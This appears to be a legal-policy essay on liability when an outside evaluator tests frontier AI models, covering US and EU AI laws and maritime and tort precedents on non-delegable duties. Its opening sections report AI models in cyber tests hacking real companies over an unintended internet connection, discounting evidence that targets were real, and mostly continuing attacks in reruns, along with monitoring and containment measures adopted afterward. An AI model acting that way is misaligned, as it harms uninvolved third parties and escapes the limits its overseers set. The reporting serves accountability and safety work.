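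Irregular said the breaches were missed because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps, and because ordinary monitoring software flags almost everything a model does in a hacking test. This explains why it was hard to recognise an attack on the wrong target, but not why nobody noticed the internet connection. Any internet traffic is a warning in a test that should have no internet access, whatever the model is doing.

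A separate incident at UK AISI shows that monitoring could work even when some traffic was legitimate. The institute had deliberately given models internet access for a test that began on 25 July, and some of them acted outside the test's scope. According to OpenAI, security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour. Google's breaches, by contrast, happened in May, but Irregular did not tell the affected developers until late July.

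The victims did not raise the alarm, and neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. By September, Anthropic had notified everyone affected. OpenAI wrote that affected third parties "were notified", without saying who notified them, while Irregular and Google each said they had made sure that victims knew. When several developers' models attack one website, each developer may assume that another company has told the owner, so a contract with a shared evaluator would need to name the company responsible for doing so.

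### Dividing the fault

Some of the fault clearly lay with Irregular, which supplied both the open connection and the clashing name. In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the company had not configured the isolation controls and had corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" suggests a more mutual problem, in which the two companies understood the set-up differently. Anthropic also reported that neither side knew of the misconfiguration. Without the contracts or the messages between the companies, outsiders can't tell whether Irregular departed from an agreed design or the two had never properly agreed on one.

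Anthropic had also written the prompt, which falsely stated that there was no internet access and set no limits on where the model could look for the hidden information. Anthropic thought clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept the model off the internet. It said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a commitment about repairs, not an admission of legal liability.

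Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the problem was managing a supplier rather than developers losing control of their models, because a single misconfigured environment was involved. Anthropic took a similar view in July, describing the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend). By 9 September Anthropic had changed its mind. It had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and further work showed that the models had discounted good evidence that the systems were real and had taken reckless actions to finish the exercise.

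Part of that work involved restarting the models from points in the original transcripts and changing the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. In a simulated version of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic was cautious about these figures, because simulations may not predict behaviour on real systems.

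This makes it harder for a developer to put all the blame on the evaluator. Irregular left the connection open, but the developer trained the model, and the model's behaviour affected how much harm followed. Google would presumably answer that Gemini behaved well. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's position that Gemini stopped on its own in all three cases, so Google did not need to announce them. But Gemini stopped only after it had got in. One of Anthropic's models also stopped when it concluded that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted it from earlier points, however, it continued the attack in most runs. A similar experiment would make Google's three cases more convincing.

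Much of the press named the developers first. Axios' headline, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), does not mention Irregular. Meta blamed Irregular by name, but CNN's headline was about a Meta model. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) added in its headline that Google had kept the matter quiet for months. Irregular was also criticized, as Martin's article and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) show. Headlines are a crude measure of blame, but they suggest that a developer's reputation suffers even when its contractor made the first mistake.

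They don't address legal liability. No court has ruled on these breaches. In August, Martin asked the companies whether victims were considering legal action or police had been in touch, and none answered. Two separate legal questions are whether an evaluator owes anything to victims it has no contract with, and whether a developer used reasonable care in choosing and supervising Irregular.

### The halt and the new conditions

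Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its search turned up the first suspicious transcripts. It resumed internal ones after a short pause. External evaluations of unreleased models stayed on hold for longer, but had restarted by 31 August. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- The test runs in a hardened environment that by default can connect only to the model itself. The evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
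- Before the test, the model tries to escape from the environment under close human supervision. The evaluator also confirms that the exercise has a solution, because a model that faces an impossible task is more likely to look for one elsewhere.
- The prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network limits. It gives these as instructions, so that a model will still have been told to stay off the internet if the connection turns out to be open.
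- Monitoring software follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model goes out of scope, the software alerts a person and ends the run.

If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator will first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. It was previously unclear who should do the checks and the live monitoring, and the conditions assign both to the evaluator. Anthropic would still have to find out whether the evaluator did them, since Irregular's clients had once believed an environment was sealed when it wasn't.

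OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees scope, isolation, monitoring, stopping rules and incident notices with outside testers. Irregular planned to document each exercise's set-up with its clients and to recheck invented names before each run. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and, after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring, had resumed most of its evaluation work by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). METR's (2026) initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that models had hacked third parties. METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

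SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an October commentary, notes that testing contracts usually cover one engagement, although an evaluator may discover months later that its equipment was wrongly configured. The client then needs to know whether its own tests ran on that equipment. The commentary proposes that every evaluation leave a record that lets the evaluator answer. A shared body would need such records for every member, because a single wrong setting could cast doubt on the clearances of many models at once, including models already on the market.

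## What AI laws require of each developer, and the weight they give to outside audits

A developer and its evaluator divide the work between them by contract, but legislation determines which of them owes that work to the public. So far, it has mostly placed that duty on the developer. Some laws require developers to get an outside assessment, but a favourable result rarely has any fixed legal effect.

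An early version of one California bill would have made courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model. Legislators removed that clause, and the law they eventually passed gives audits much less weight.

### State laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it assesses dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, and protects the model from theft.

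The framework must also describe the developer's approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and to check its safeguards. This doesn't require the developer to hire anyone, and a developer could apparently comply by describing an approach in which outsiders do very little. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If enough developers adopted SAFA's standards, they might count as such practices, and each large developer would then have to explain how it used them.

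A framework binds the company that wrote it. If a SAFA member promises in its framework to send every new model to SAFA and then releases one without doing so, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million under SB 53. Even if the member sends the model, it must still keep its other promises, such as reviewing its safeguards before release. The hospital in the earlier example could not sue for a breach of SB 53, but it could still sue for negligence.

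A member could even break the law by citing a clearance. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. If the developer that fine-tuned its model and gave it a terminal after the tests announced that SAFA had cleared the model, without mentioning those changes, it would find the announcement hard to defend.

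New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it follows California's approach closely but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, goes further by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028. That duty is separate from the duties the auditor checks. A company that has its accounts audited on time, for example, has met its audit duty even if the auditor finds that the accounts are wrong.

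### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools", which includes adversarial testing, where testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, allow either internal testing or independent external testing. An outsider can therefore run the tests, but the provider must still ensure that they are done and must act on the results.

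Providers can rely on the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. When it appeared in July 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to sign it, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused.

The Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model in addition to testing it themselves, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the full process. The second applies if the signatory looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any.

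A signatory that cannot find an available evaluator must still account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. A SAFA member that could not get an evaluation slot before its launch date would need a wider safety margin or more evidence of its own.

The Code also requires signatories to define who within the company oversees systemic risk, who manages it day to day, who monitors it and who provides assurance that the process works. Outsiders may help with assurance, but the signatory itself decides whether the risks are acceptable and whether to go ahead with the model.

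Following the Code does not settle the matter either, because under its own terms adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The Act gives a stronger benefit to providers that follow a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards organisation adopts at the Commission's request. These providers get a "presumption of conformity" with the duties that the standard covers. SAFA's own standards would not qualify unless one of those organisations adopted them. Even then, the presumption would come from the provider's compliance with the standard, and it would concern the provider's duties under the Act, which is a separate question from whether the provider is liable to a hospital suing for damages in a national court.

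### California's abandoned presumption of care

SB 813, a bill by California state senator Jerry McNerney, began as a plan for private certification, described in the legislature's official summaries of the bill's successive versions (collected in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026). The attorney general would approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each organization would submit a plan for dealing with risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons, malign persuasion and models that escape their developer's control. It would then certify models that met its requirements and withdraw certification from those that no longer did.

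In return, certified developers would get protection in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. If the model was certified when the injury happened, the law would create a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care, which the court would have to accept unless the plaintiff produced enough evidence against it.

In the hospital's case, the developer would produce its certificate, and the court would presume that the developer had been careful. The hospital could try to rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that the developer had altered the model after certification or ignored its own engineers' warnings. If the hospital could show only that the model had helped the attackers, it would lose on the question of care.

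The hospital would normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption might have changed less than either its opponents or its supporters expected. Its effect would have depended on how much evidence a court required to overcome it. It could still have affected cases that never reached trial, because a hospital with a weak case would have had more reason to settle for less or drop the claim.

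The certificate also had to be in force at the time of the injury, which in the hospital's case came four months after release. This would have given a developer a reason to keep its certification current. But if the certifier was slow to notice a new weakness, the developer would have kept its protection until the certifier acted.

The strongest argument for the presumption is that companies need a reason to join a voluntary scheme. A developer that invites a demanding assessor pays fees, gives up some secrecy and creates a record that a future plaintiff could use against it. Legal protection would make this worthwhile and give the developer some idea in advance of what a court would regard as careful.

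Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has championed independent verification, makes a wider case for private verifiers in its statement praising a later federal bill. It argues that because AI is hard to measure and changes too quickly for fixed rules, government should license competing verifiers, let them improve their methods, and revoke the licences of those whose work fails in practice. This is a good argument for having verifiers, but it does not show that their approval should protect a developer in court, and the bill contains no such protection.

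The main objection is that competition between verifiers could lower standards. If a certificate has legal value, developers have a reason to choose the verifier most likely to grant one, and verifiers have a reason to be lenient to attract clients. The threat of losing its licence might restrain a verifier, but severe harms are rare, and a lax verifier could operate for years before one occurred.

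The presumption can also be hard to rebut, because the facts most likely to rebut it are in the developer's test records and internal messages, which the injured person cannot see before suing. Lawyers can demand documents once a case is under way, but many injured people would first need to find a lawyer willing to take the case without knowing what the documents contained. If several developers used the same faulty certification test, as they had used Irregular's faulty exercise, they could all gain a presumption of care they did not deserve.

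The presumption disappeared in the rewrite that replaced these regulatory organisations with independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors that the state designates as having the right expertise. The summary of the rewritten bill lists SB 53 as existing law and the summary of the version with the presumption does not, so the change came after the governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The summaries give no reason for the change, but the rewrite also removed the certification of models, which left no certified models for the presumption to cover.

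Successive amendments narrowed the bill. One later version would have had a new state commission develop standards for AI auditors, and would have taken effect only if the legislature also passed AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors. The final version dropped the commission and the link to AB 1405, and gave the commission's work to California's existing Government Operations Agency.

### What an audit counts for under SB 813

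Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Under the enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California.

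The law replaces the presumption with one sentence, in section 8898.4(b). In an action alleging that someone's development, modification or use of an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court can consider the audit but does not have to presume that the developer was careful. It decides how much weight the audit deserves under the ordinary law of negligence.

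The wording makes it relevant whether an audit was performed, but does not mention what the auditor found. If the auditor warned that the safeguards were weak and the developer released the model anyway, the hospital would have more reason than the developer to show the audit to the court.

The audit must also follow a standard identified under the new law. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop its procedures and criteria, so the provision may have little effect in its first year. A court could still consider other evaluations under its normal rules of evidence.

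It is also uncertain whether a dangerous-capability evaluation is the kind of audit the legislature meant. The law defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework fits that definition well. Testing whether a model can break into a network fits less well, though it could form part of a larger audit. Section 8898.4(b) refers only to "an audit", so the question is open to argument.

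Under the same section, failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself create liability. The state also does not endorse any AI system by designating an assessor or publishing criteria, so a developer could not truthfully advertise an IVO's audit as California's approval of its model.

SAFA might struggle to become an IVO. When designating an IVO, the agency must consider whether the organisation is free from the assessed company's control and has no "operational or management dependence" on it. An IVO may charge the companies it assesses a market rate if the fee does not depend on the result. Being paid by its members would therefore not alone rule SAFA out, but having them on its board might. SAFA could instead contribute to the working groups on standards that the law requires the agency to convene, which include engineers from competing AI companies.

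### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill that Fathom praised is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would require two separate kinds of outside review (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The first is an annual compliance audit. It would apply to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Each would have to publish a frontier AI framework and pay an independent third party to check whether it had substantially complied with that framework. The audit would catch a developer that broke its own rules, but a developer with weak rules could pass by following them.

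The second kind is meant to deal with weak rules. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for models the developer used only internally. It would report at least every six months.

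The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

Suppose an IVO estimates that a model will save five lives a year through medical research, and that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance it will contribute to an attack killing 1,000 people. The expected loss is 0.1 lives a year, far less than the five saved. If the chance of an attack were really 1 in 100, the expected loss would be 10 lives a year and the model would fail. Experts could easily disagree by that much about an attack that has never happened. A shared body's report that a model was below a capability threshold would help the IVO estimate the risk but not the benefits.

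After each report, the developer would have 14 days to describe how it was responding to the recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether that response was adequate, and the developer would have to send that opinion to the government. The bill does not expressly require the developer to carry out the recommendations, but it directs the Commerce Department to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and those rules might require it. Fathom wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent.

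The bill deals fairly well with changes after a test. The IVO could demand records, staff interviews and access to systems, and a developer that refused would face penalties of up to $1 million a day. If the IVO concluded that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have to report this within seven days. In the earlier example of a model fine-tuned during the 30 days before release, an IVO with this access could discover the change without relying on the developer to mention it, though it would still have to ask for the right records.

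IVOs could also subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists. The IVO would remain "fully responsible for the assessment", and the subcontractor would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest. SAFA probably could not become an IVO, because applicants would have to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry, and the bill would also make it difficult for SAFA to work as a subcontractor. An IVO could still adopt SAFA's test methods if the Commerce Department accepted the IVO's plan.

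### Liability and emergency powers in the bill

Under the bill, a favourable assessment gives a developer no defence in court and no presumption of care. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could order the developer to suspend or restrict it, whatever the IVO had concluded. Violating such an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

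These orders would also limit the government. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, they would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could presumably still impose export controls on other grounds. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Anthropic had complained that its dispute over Fable 5 followed no such procedure.

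The bill protects IVOs much more than developers. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over losses from a catastrophic risk posed by a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for deaths and serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. After a disaster, victims would more realistically sue the developer. Because the immunity applies to catastrophic risk, it might not cover an attack on a single hospital that injured ten patients, and an IVO could then face ordinary claims.

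An IVO could still lose its licence if the models it had verified had inadequate safeguards. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to apply it. Fathom describes verifiers under the bill as accountable for real-world outcomes. Their licences do depend on those outcomes, but verifiers would mostly not be financially accountable for the largest harms.

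### State law and the bill's prospects

As introduced, the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all impose duties in these areas. The bill does not define "new", so how much of these laws would survive depends partly on whether the term covers duties that predate the federal law.

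Generally applicable state laws would remain, so the hospital could probably still sue for negligence. California's rule on the relevance of audits would probably remain too, because it governs how courts treat evidence and imposes no obligation on developers.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports compulsory audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far in a statement published by Capitol Releases, but it wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill's framework and compliance-audit duties would begin a year after enactment at the earliest. The duty to retain an IVO would begin at least a year after the government first licensed one with the capacity to take on the work. The bill does not postpone its restriction on state law to match, so for a year or more neither the states nor the federal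 government might be able to require an outside audit.

Trahan has since revised the bill. According to a summary she released on 19 November, the federal rules would become a minimum, and more protective state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The full text had not appeared by 29 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not endorsed the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

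The original bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July and had seen no further action by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but President Trump could veto their bills. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects pressure for frontier safety legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain.

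For now, the closest thing to a national arrangement is the unenforceable White House Accord, whose voluntary measures include internal and external safety audits, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

| Law or proposal | Duty-holder | Role of the outsider | Legal effect of a favourable finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) and the RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Each large frontier developer | Assesses risks and safeguards to the extent that the developer's framework provides | No presumption of care; can show that the developer kept a promise to use an outsider |
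| SB 315 (Illinois) | Each developer that the Act covers | Carries out an independent audit every year from 2028 | The audit itself meets the duty to have one |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (EU) | Each provider of a model with systemic risk | Under the Code, tests the model in addition to the provider, with two exceptions | Helps to demonstrate compliance, but is not conclusive |
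| SB 813, early version (California, abandoned) | Developers that chose certification | Certifies models and can withdraw certification | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
| SB 813, as enacted (California, from 2027) | No developer has to take part | Audits under a standard identified through the state | The audit is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced (US, not law) | Large developers for compliance audits; very large ones also for IVO assessments | Checks compliance with the framework; a licensed IVO also judges whether it is adequate | No defence or presumption; the government can still restrict the model |
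| White House Accord (US) | The companies that signed | Audits safety alongside internal auditors | None |

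## Duties that others can perform but that cannot be passed to them

Existing AI laws mostly leave the hospital to sue for negligence. If the developer had done all its own testing, it would be liable for its testers' carelessness. It may not be liable if the careless testers worked for a shared body.

Suppose the developer submitted the right version of the model with its best prompts and tools, changed nothing afterwards, and had no reason to doubt the body's report. But one of the body's testers carelessly forgot to lift a 50-step limit, so the model looked weaker than it was. Because the developer itself was not careless, the hospital can recover damages from it only if the developer is legally liable for the tester's mistake.

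### The ordinary rule and its exception

A company is liable for its employees' negligence, but if it hires an independent contractor (a separate business that does the work in its own way), it is usually liable only for its own mistakes, such as choosing a contractor it should have known was incompetent. In *Woodland v Essex County Council*, a leading UK Supreme Court decision, Lord Sumption (2013) explained that negligence generally depends on fault, so people are not ordinarily liable for what others do.

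Courts make exceptions, which they call non-delegable duties. Despite the name, the work itself "may well be delegable, and usually is", as Sumption wrote, but the duty-holder remains liable if somebody does it carelessly. In 1883, for example, the House of Lords considered a householder whose builder had cut into a wall shared with the house next door. The householder was free to hire the builder and to make him promise to cover any losses, but the neighbour could still recover from the householder.

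A developer with a non-delegable duty would therefore do nothing wrong by sending its model to SAFA. But it would have to pay damages if SAFA's staff did the tests badly and somebody was hurt as a result.

This is still different from strict liability, under which a defendant pays even if everyone was careful:

| Who was careless | Ordinary duty of care | Non-delegable duty | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
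| The developer | Developer liable | Developer liable | Developer liable |
| Only the shared body | Developer not liable | Developer liable | Developer liable |
| Nobody | Developer not liable | Developer not liable | Developer liable |

Whether the duty is ordinary or non-delegable therefore matters only when the evaluation body was careless and the developer was not. If the developer had fine-tuned the model after the tests and told nobody, the hospital could rely on the developer's own carelessness.

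### The Muncaster Castle

The best-known case on delegating due diligence concerns the *Muncaster Castle*, a ship that loaded cases of ox tongues in Sydney for London in May 1953. Sea water got into the hold on the way. Surveyors from Lloyd's Register had inspected the ship earlier that year, according to the CMI Database, which summarizes maritime judgments. Workers had opened the covers over some valves for the inspection, and a fitter from a reputable ship repair firm then closed them without tightening the nuts properly. The covers worked loose in rough weather.

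Only the fitter had been negligent. The shipowner had hired a competent firm and had a superintendent oversee the work. Prudent owners did not normally have someone watch a skilled fitter tighten nuts, and neither looking at the nuts nor tapping them with a spanner would have revealed the fault.

The contract incorporated the Hague Rules, a 1924 international convention that requires a carrier to "exercise due diligence" to make its ship seaworthy. The trial judge held that the owner had exercised due diligence, and the Court of Appeal agreed, according to the CMI Database's summary of the first appeal. The House of Lords unanimously reversed that decision in *Riverstone Meat v Lancashire Shipping* (1961), usually known as *The Muncaster Castle*.

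According to the CMI Database, Lord Radcliffe found both readings of the wording awkward. The shipowner's reading turned a duty to make the ship seaworthy into a duty to see that somebody else did so, while the cargo owner's made the carrier responsible for acts that were not legally its own. Since the wording did not settle the matter, the judges looked at the history of the phrase "due diligence". Before the Hague Rules, carriers had promised absolutely that their ships were seaworthy, and paid even for defects nobody could have found. The phrase came from earlier statutes that relaxed this promise, including the American Harter Act of 1893. Courts had read those statutes as excusing hidden defects but still requiring diligence in the work itself, whoever did it.

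The judges also had practical reasons. It would be odd if a cargo owner's rights depended on whether the shipowner gave a repair to its own staff or to an outside firm. They could not find a workable way to decide which contractors a shipowner should answer for. Lord Radcliffe concluded that "the carriers must answer for anything that has been done amiss in the work".

### The objection that the carrier did nothing wrong

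The obvious objection to holding the shipowner liable is that it had done nothing wrong. The marine insurer Gard, in *The Court of Appeal re-affirms the law on exercise of due diligence* (2009), acknowledges that many people might find the result unfair. It asks what more an owner could do beyond acting responsibly and choosing a reputable contractor, and answers "probably 'not very much'". If so, making the owner pay gives it little reason to behave differently.

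But the cargo owner had done nothing wrong either, and one of the two had to bear the loss unless they could recover it from the repairer. The shipowner had chosen the repairer and could have bargained for a promise of reimbursement, while the cargo owner had no say in the repairs. The loss was small (£974 plus interest and costs), but the same rule applies to much larger ones.

British shipowners tried to get the rule changed at an international conference in Stockholm in 1963. Clarke (1976) reported that their proposal had still not won diplomatic approval, mainly because of opposition from continental Europe.

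### Good systems are not enough

The UK Supreme Court applied the rule again in 2021, to a shipowner that had good procedures. The container ship *CMA CGM Libra* ran aground while leaving the Chinese port of Xiamen in May 2011. A notice on board warned that many places near the port were shallower than the charts showed, but the master and second officer had not recorded the warning on the working chart or in the passage plan. The master then left the marked channel, and the ship hit a shoal.

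Salvage cost about $9.5 million. The shipowners asked the cargo owners to contribute under a maritime rule that spreads the cost of saving a voyage. Some cargo owners refused to pay about $800,000, arguing that the shipowners' own lack of due diligence had caused the grounding.

In *Alize 1954 and another v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others*, the shipowners argued that they had supplied a competent master, up-to-date charts and a proper system for planning voyages, and that they audited the system. The opposing expert did not criticise the system or the auditing, but the owners still lost. Lord Hamblen (2021) held that the carrier needed such systems but that having them was not enough to fulfil its duty. The officers had planned the voyage carelessly, so the ship had set out unseaworthy and the owners were responsible, even though navigation required special skill that the owners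 lacked. He accepted "non-delegable" as a useful summary of *The Muncaster Castle*, although the officers in his case were the owners' employees and not contractors.

If the same rule applied to AI, a developer would be responsible for mistakes in a particular evaluation even if it proved that it had a sound safety framework and an evaluator more expert than itself.

Under the shipping rule, however, a carrier is not liable for hidden mistakes a shipbuilder made before the ship came into the carrier's "orbit", Lord Radcliffe's word for its sphere of responsibility. The carrier must inspect the ship carefully when it takes over and fix any defects it can reasonably discover. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer that builds a product on another company's open model would have to test the model carefully, but would not be liable for a hidden mistake in the original training.

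Gard suggests another limit, which no court had tested. A carrier probably answers for work done specifically for its ship, but might not answer for a faulty part from a manufacturer that supplies navigational equipment to the whole industry. On this view, SAFA would resemble the repairer if it tested a member's model, and the manufacturer if it only published tests for everyone to use. A developer misled by a flaw in the published tests would then have a better defence than one whose evaluator made a mistake while testing its model.

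Carriers must also prove that they were diligent. In *The Fjord Wind*, a case Gard describes, an engine bearing failed hours after a ship left Argentina. The owners had investigated earlier failures and consulted the engine builders each time, but they lost because they gave the court no evidence of what the builders had done. In a negligence case, the hospital would bear the burden of proof instead, and it would need SAFA's logs to discover the forgotten 50-step limit.

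These cases differ from the hospital's mainly because they depended on a convention written into contracts of carriage, while the hospital has no contract with the developer. A bank that bought the model under a promise of careful testing would be in a stronger position because, as Sumption observed, someone who contracts to do work carefully is normally taken to promise that whoever does it will be careful.

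### The five features in Woodland

Courts have also imposed non-delegable duties where there was no contract. In *Woodland*, a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson in 2000. The teacher and lifeguard worked for a contractor, not for the council responsible for the school. The Supreme Court held that the council would be liable if negligence by the teacher or lifeguard had caused the injury, and sent the case back to the lower court to find the facts.

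Sumption listed five features of cases where a non-delegable duty arises from the relationship between the parties. The hospital's case has some of these features but lacks the most important one.

| Feature | The pupil | The hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The injured party is especially vulnerable or depends on the defendant's protection | A young child in a swimming pool | Partly: it could not test the model, but it ran its own network security |
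| An earlier relationship put the injured party in the defendant's care and gave the defendant a positive duty to protect it | The school had charge of her during lessons | No: it had no dealings with the developer |
| The injured party had no control over how the defendant performed the duty | She had no say in who taught her | Yes: it had no say in who tested the model |
| The defendant delegated an essential part of the duty, along with its control over the injured party | The contractor supervised her in the pool | No: the developer delegated testing, but had no control over the hospital to delegate |
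| The contractor was negligent in the delegated work itself | This is what she alleged | Yes: the tester left the step limit on |

A company that offered an AI service to care for children in place of a school might be said to have taken charge of them. Giving someone ordinary access to a chatbot probably wouldn't be enough, and most victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon would never have used the model.

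Sumption also distinguished a duty to do something from a duty to arrange for somebody else to do it. He agreed with an earlier decision that a local authority was not liable when it hired a taxi firm to take children to school, because it only had to arrange and pay for the transport. This distinction could matter under AI laws, since Illinois requires developers to get an annual audit, which resembles a duty to arrange, while the EU requires the provider itself to evaluate its model, which looks more like a duty to perform.

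Sumption also approved an earlier decision that is particularly useful to developers, *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust*. A hospital had sent a tissue sample to an independent laboratory, and it was not liable for the laboratory's negligence because it was not treating the patient. A developer could similarly argue that it sent its model to a competent tester and that the people later harmed had never been in its care.

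### English law on hazardous work

English law has an older category of non-delegable duties for unusually dangerous work, which do not depend on a relationship with the victim. The closest precedent for the hospital may be *The Pass of Ballater* (1942). The defendants relied on a consulting engineer to check that a ship's compartment was free of gas, but nobody had tested it. Mr Justice Langton held the defendants liable even if the engineer alone was at fault. He said that people who use things that are dangerous in themselves must take care themselves and also ensure that care is taken.

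The defendants had relied on an expert for a safety check, much as a developer relies on an evaluator. But a court might not accept that a model is inherently dangerous, as gas in a ship's compartment is, since most people use models for harmless work. Sumption also thought that many decisions in this category drew arbitrary lines between ordinary and extraordinary hazards and might need re-examination, though he did not have to decide that question because swimming lessons are not unusually hazardous. Elsewhere in the judgment, he warned that the degree of risk cannot by itself make a duty non-delegable, because ordinary law already requires more care when the danger is greater.

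### Maloney v. Rath and the American categories

American courts have been more willing to apply non-delegable duties owed to strangers. Ramona Rath's brakes failed as she pulled up behind Kathleen Maloney at a California traffic light. Three months earlier, a mechanic had overhauled the brakes and fitted a hose so that it rubbed against a wheel. Two weeks before the accident, he had inspected and repaired the car again after another collision. Rath had no reason to suspect a problem, and only a mechanic could have found it.

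Although he refused to make drivers strictly liable for brake failures, Chief Justice Traynor (1968) held in *Maloney v. Rath* that the driver, Rath, could not delegate her duty of care over her brakes, so her mechanic's negligence gave her no defence. He reasoned that she benefited from driving the car and had chosen the mechanic. She could have insisted on one with enough money to pay for his mistakes, or asked him to promise to reimburse her. Her insurance was a proper cost of driving, and keeping brakes in order was very important to the public.

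Most of this applies well to a developer. It profits from the model, can buy insurance, and can bargain with its evaluator far more effectively than Rath could with her mechanic. The weakest point is the choice of evaluator, since a member could not pick a better or richer one if the law required every developer to use one shared body. That problem would not arise with SAFA as planned, because the developers are creating it themselves.

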